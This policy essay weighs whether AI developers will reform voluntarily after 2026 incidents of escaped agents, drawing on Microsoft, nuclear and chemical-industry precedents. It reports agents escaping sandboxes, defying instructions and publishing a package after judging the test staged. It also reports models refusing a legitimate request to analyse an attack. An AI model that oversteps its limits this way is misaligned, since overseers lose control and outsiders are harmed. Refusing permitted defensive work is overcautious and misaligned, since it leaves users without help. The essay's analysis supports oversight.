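On 3 November Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily in their choice. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats plan to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents. House members from both parties have also formed an AI safety caucus, which intends to help write bills and look into the causes of incidents as they happen.

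The main bill under revision is the FRONTIER Act, by Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte. Trahan's new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. It would override only weaker state laws, whereas Anthropic's draft would displace some state rules altogether. Obernolte had not accepted the changes by the end of November, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

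She would still need some Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, four more than the Democrats will have, and President Trump could veto anything that passes. Democrats also disagree about who should handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, has not ruled out a special committee, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own powers. States may therefore move first. New York and Illinois already have frameworks modelled on SB 53, and the elections gave Democrats full control of six more state governments.

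## How far does the Microsoft case carry over to AI developers?

Commentators have compared the Hugging Face attack with the first large internet worm and with a nuclear accident. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, called it the "most consequential hack" since the Morris worm of 1988. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) develops this comparison. Like OpenAI's tests, the Morris worm was an experiment that got out of control. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, wanted to measure the size of the network, but a mistake in his program made it spread far too aggressively. It disabled about 6,000 machines, a tenth of the internet at the time.

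The Morris worm led to the founding of the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon, which published the Nimda advisory 13 years later. The team began with four part-time workers, and similar teams around the world took more than a decade to learn to trust one another. The Foundation wants a network like this for AI incidents, built much faster, and warns against simply banning whole categories of experiments. This is sensible advice about responding to attacks, but the precedent is discouraging about vendors, because Code Red, like the Morris worm, used holes that vendors had shipped.

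The phrase "normal accident" comes from Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984 that even flawless management can't prevent every accident in a complex system. The phrase doesn't fit OpenAI's case well, because the company had left its better monitors off during the tests and missed a warning in May.

Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, recall that some experts had expected governments to act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI", referring to the 1979 nuclear plant accident in Pennsylvania. The Microsoft case is a closer comparison than Three Mile Island because it also involved a software company and damage across the internet. But it differs from the AI case in several ways that affect whether a company will reform voluntarily.

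### Who is harmed, and can buyers leave?

Most of the worms' direct victims were Microsoft's customers, so the company had to deal with their support calls. The victims of the 2026 incidents were mostly not customers of the AI developers. In one of Anthropic's three incidents, Claude Mythos 5 found instructions telling developers to install a software package that did not exist, and published a package under that name. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) reports that this package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 computers whose owners had nothing to do with the test. Those owners could not put pressure on Anthropic by cancelling a contract, because they had none with it.

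This makes voluntary reform less likely, because a company loses less money when it harms strangers than when it harms its customers. Customers might still conclude that a developer unable to control its own tests can't protect their data. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, Jake Williams of IANS Research asked, "why would any enterprise ever trust them with sensitive data again?" But none of the developers' reforms is known to have followed a threat like the one the US Air Force made to Microsoft.

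AI customers can probably switch suppliers more easily than Windows users could. Hugging Face needed an AI model to analyse an attack while it was happening, but American models refused because requests to study an attack look much like requests to prepare one. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own servers.

Buyers can switch AI developers more easily than they could leave Microsoft, which should give them more power. But Hugging Face switched because the safeguards were too strict for its work, so buyers can also push developers to weaken them. Customers who leave OpenAI over its escaped agents will find that Anthropic, Google and Meta have had escapes too. Outsiders can't easily tell whose controls are better, which is the used-car problem that Ross Anderson described. On balance, easier switching makes voluntary reform only slightly more likely.

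### Is there a known remedy?

Microsoft's engineers knew how to remove a buffer overrun once they found it, and /GS and the firewall could stop attacks on some of those they missed. Nobody has an equally reliable fix for a model that breaks rules to finish a task. Marius Hobbhahn heads Apollo Research, which became one of OpenAI's outside assessors in November. He said the attack was clear evidence that society doesn't know how to make such agents fully safe.

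Microsoft's security chief, Hayete Gallot, wrote in 2026 that frontier models "cannot be trusted", whoever makes them, according to Windows Central's *New Microsoft guidance warns that “trusted” AI agents carry serious security*. Microsoft's answer is to contain agents and have other AI programs, which it calls Guardian Agents, check every action before the agents take it.

Containment is much better understood than model behaviour. Engineers know how to change the three conditions that the Institute for Security and Technology found in every incident it studied: someone had switched off some of the safeguards, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had a route to the internet.

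However, a sandbox has to become stronger as models improve, whereas a correct length check in a program does not. Earlier OpenAI models had run into the same sandbox flaw and stopped trying, but a more capable model got through.

We should expect AI developers to do more voluntarily to contain their models than to improve how the models behave. Better sandboxes and monitoring are known remedies that a developer can buy at a fairly predictable cost. The remedy for bad behaviour in the models themselves is still unknown, so a company could spend years on it without being able to show that the work had succeeded.

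### Can a developer afford to wait?

Microsoft had competitors in servers, but none was likely to make Windows obsolete while Microsoft's programmers spent two months looking for flaws. AI developers fear that a rival could overtake them during such a pause. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that executives and researchers increasingly believe they cannot safely slow the race on their own, and want governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain everyone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously.

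Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that good intentions have not been enough to resist this pressure. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic feared what corporations like Google would do with AI, but Schneier and Sanders argue that the same market incentives then took over their own companies.

A made-up example shows why the number of competitors matters. Suppose a safety measure costs a company $100 million and saves its industry $300 million by preventing a loss of trust. A company with the whole market to itself would pay, because it would keep all the savings. If five equal companies share the market, one that acts alone saves only $60 million, so it loses $40 million. But if all five act and the savings add up, the industry saves $1.5 billion, and each company saves $300 million after spending $100 million.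 *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) identifies this as a basic difficulty: the whole industry often bears the cost of failing to regulate itself, so each company is tempted to leave the work to others.

The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because some costs fall only on the company whose agents escape. California sued OpenAI, not its rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic have also shown that they can stop for two weeks or delay a model for six weeks. Microsoft's security work delayed Windows Server 2003 by many months, and AI developers probably can't wait that long unless their competitors do too. Competition therefore makes voluntary reform less likely, especially when the reform is slow and expensive.

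Bill Gates, whose 2002 memo committed Microsoft to change, now wants international rules for powerful AI models. In December 2026 he told *The Economist* that the United States should start talks about them, including with China, according to Профиль's *Билл Гейтс предупредил о кибератаках невиданных масштабов с помощью ИИ*. He was mainly worried about criminals and terrorists using AI, not about escaped agents. But no single developer could solve that problem either, because attackers could switch to another company's model.

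### Failures inside the company

Microsoft's flaws were in products that anyone could buy and examine. Outside researchers could find the flaws and count the infected computers without Microsoft's permission. The AI failures began inside companies, in tests that outsiders could not see.

The LessWrong essay *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public* calls it "highly fortunate" that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, because the public would not otherwise know about the company's internal failures. This is slightly overstated, since independent researchers found the agents' messages on a German wiki, though they could find only what the agents had left in public. In August, outsiders still did not know whether other organisations had been hit or exactly what the testers had told the agents to do. Without those instructions, it is hard to say how much of the behaviour came from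 the model and how much from careless wording.

The government also concentrated on released products. It asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 Sol while the two discussed its safeguards, and OpenAI made the model widely available on 9 July. The same week, Sol was one of two models that attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them. Peter Wallich, who used to work at the UK's AI Security Institute, told Kahn and Forlini that most AI regulation is "fundamentally limited" because it doesn't cover models used only inside a company.

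Secrecy makes voluntary reform less likely, because failures that nobody hears about don't embarrass a company or drive away its customers. But these failures are also easier to correct than Microsoft's were. OpenAI could stop its own tests immediately, whereas Microsoft needed millions of computer owners to install a patch.

### Faulty products or "rogue" agents?

When a customer sued Microsoft after Blaster, the company replied that criminals had caused the damage. OpenAI and Anthropic can't say this, because no criminal directed their agents. Some critics think the word "rogue" lets them blame the agents instead. In *‘Going rogue’*, Ahmed (2026) argues that if people believe agents act on their own, the humans who build them seem less responsible. He quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who said Anthropic's agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". Ahmed also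 borrows Kate Crawford's phrase "accountability laundering" for cases where designers, deployers and customers can all avoid blame because nobody is sure who is responsible.

Security experts make a similar argument in ETV Bharat's *Worries About An AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* (2026). Vishal Misra of Columbia University said the agents did what they were trained to do in sandboxes whose security was "extremely lax". Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, who works for the security firm SentinelOne and sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the Hugging Face attack negligence.

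The evidence for negligence is strong, but Seth's description goes too far, because ordinary faulty software does not search for a way around an instruction. Anthropic's instructions wrongly told its agents that they had no internet access and set no limits on where they could go. Even so, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package would be a real attack on the real internet and was "not okay", then concluded that the environment was staged and went ahead. An OpenAI model spent about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to post its results on GitHub, although it was explicitly told to post them only to Slack.

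If the agents are faulty products, the developer has to repair them, and courts can use existing law to make it do so, as California is trying to do. If they are "rogue", the problem seems too big for any one company, and attention shifts to governments, joint research and limits on how capable models may become. One reason to worry about rogue agents, according to Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, is that an agent might find a way to run on another company's computers, where its developer could not switch it off.

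An agent can be both a faulty product and hard to control. Even if nobody knows how to make it safe, its developer can keep it away from other people's computers. Treating the agent as a faulty product makes voluntary reform more likely, because the developer then has nobody else to blame.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

Microsoft is only one company, so it helps to look at industries that tried to regulate themselves after a disaster. US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident, having realised that an accident at one plant could damage all of them. Barnett and King quote INPO's founding chairman in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee."

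Joseph Rees studied INPO in detail and judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, draw three likely reasons for this success from his work. The industry had few companies, government regulation reduced competition between them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could punish an operator that ignored INPO. Rees called the Commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice gave the Commission its own assessment of a member, and in one of those cases the Commission ordered a shutdown.

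Frontier AI also has few companies, but they compete fiercely, and no American regulator has the Commission's established power over them. The government came close in June 2026, when it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, after Amazon found a way around Fable's protections against hacking. Anthropic had to disable both models for everyone, including its own employees. The government lifted the controls two weeks later, after Anthropic had strengthened Fable's safeguards and agreed to help create a common scale for rating such weaknesses. Anthropic's response to legal pressure was quick and costly, and it came a month before the embarrassment of the Hugging Face attack. But the controls were temporary and applied to models that Anthropic had already released.

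According to a Bloomberg report that Kahn and Forlini cite, the White House was considering a self-regulatory body for AI modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had suggested a similar arrangement, with companies taking part voluntarily until the safety assessments proved reliable. INPO's history suggests that the voluntary stage would work better if a regulator could already punish companies that ignored the body.

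### The chemical industry after Bhopal

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. The industry's US trade association started a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989 and made every member join.

Members had to follow more than 100 management practices, but the programme set no targets for reducing pollution. Each company assessed itself once a year. The association, whose approach a board member described as "velvet glove, but no iron fist", had never expelled a company for failing to comply.

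King and Lenox tested whether membership made a difference. They studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, members and non-members, from 1987 to 1996. Companies had to report their toxic emissions to the government every year. The researchers gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals, then estimated what a plant of a given size would normally emit in its sector that year:

expected emissions = *α* + *β*₁*s* + *β*₂*s*²

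Here *s* is the plant's size, based on its number of employees, and the other terms are estimated separately for each sector and year. A plant's score was its actual emissions minus its expected emissions, so a positive score meant it emitted more than similar plants. The researchers averaged the scores for each company and measured how that average changed from year to year.

Members were dirtier than similar non-members at the start, and they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox repeated the analysis controlling for permanent differences between companies, the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant, but this test relies only on companies that joined or left during the period. They were more confident that membership had not helped than that it had done harm. The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, but members did not cut theirs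 any faster than non-members. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier by comparison.

Responsible Care did seem to protect the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company hurt other companies more after a major crisis, but less once the programme existed. So a trade association can repair its members' reputation without fixing the problem that damaged it.

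The programme may have done more to prevent accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69.3 percent. A second method gave only 0.66, or about 15 percent from the same starting rate. The larger estimate assumes that pressure from pollution regulators affected accidents only by making companies more likely to join. That is debatable because a company under such pressure might also run its plants more carefully. If the programme did reduce accidents but not pollution, one explanation is that accidents are more likely than routine emissions to make the news.

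Outside checks seemed the obvious improvement. King says in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective self-regulation programmes rely on impartial checks, and on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation. In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) want outside checks for AI developers too.

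Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory in 2005. In *Third‐Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) used data from 821 plants and found no discernible effect on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Perhaps the certifiers could confirm that a company had the required procedures but not that the procedures worked. OpenAI's outside assessors could have the same problem if they are allowed to examine a safety test but not the incidents it failed to prevent.

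Researchers could study Responsible Care only because the law made both member and non-member companies publish their emissions. There is no comparable public record of escapes for AI developers, so it would be hard to tell if a voluntary programme was succeeding.

### What will happen when attention fades?

The three explanations for corporate reform make different predictions about a quiet year with no widely reported escape:

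| | If embarrassment is enough | If buyers are needed | If the law is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of internal tests | Shrinks until the next escape makes the news | Lasts if customers ask about it | Lasts where a rule or court order requires it |
| Pauses and delayed releases | Follow bad publicity | Follow lost or threatened contracts | Follow orders, or the fear of them |
| Outside assessors | Lose access as public interest fades | Keep access if large customers want their findings | Keep access if the law guarantees it |
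| Developers with no known escape | Change little | Change if their customers demand it | Change as much as the others, if the law covers them |

Some reforms could survive under any of these explanations. OpenAI's Control Room, like the Windows firewall, keeps working unless someone decides to remove it, so we would learn little about OpenAI's motives from seeing it survive.

A better test is whether companies keep up reforms that cost money every day, such as OpenAI's monitoring, or that managers must keep renewing, such as its agreements with outside assessors. If these safeguards weaken in a year without major incidents, while customers keep buying and no new rule takes effect, embarrassment had probably kept them in place. If they last, the reason will be harder to identify, because a company may also have learned from its mistakes or still fear a lawsuit.

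The three explanations differ most when no outsider notices an escape. Embarrassment and buyer pressure give the developer little reason to report it. A law gives the developer a reason to report it only if the law covers internal tests and the developer expects to be punished for staying silent.
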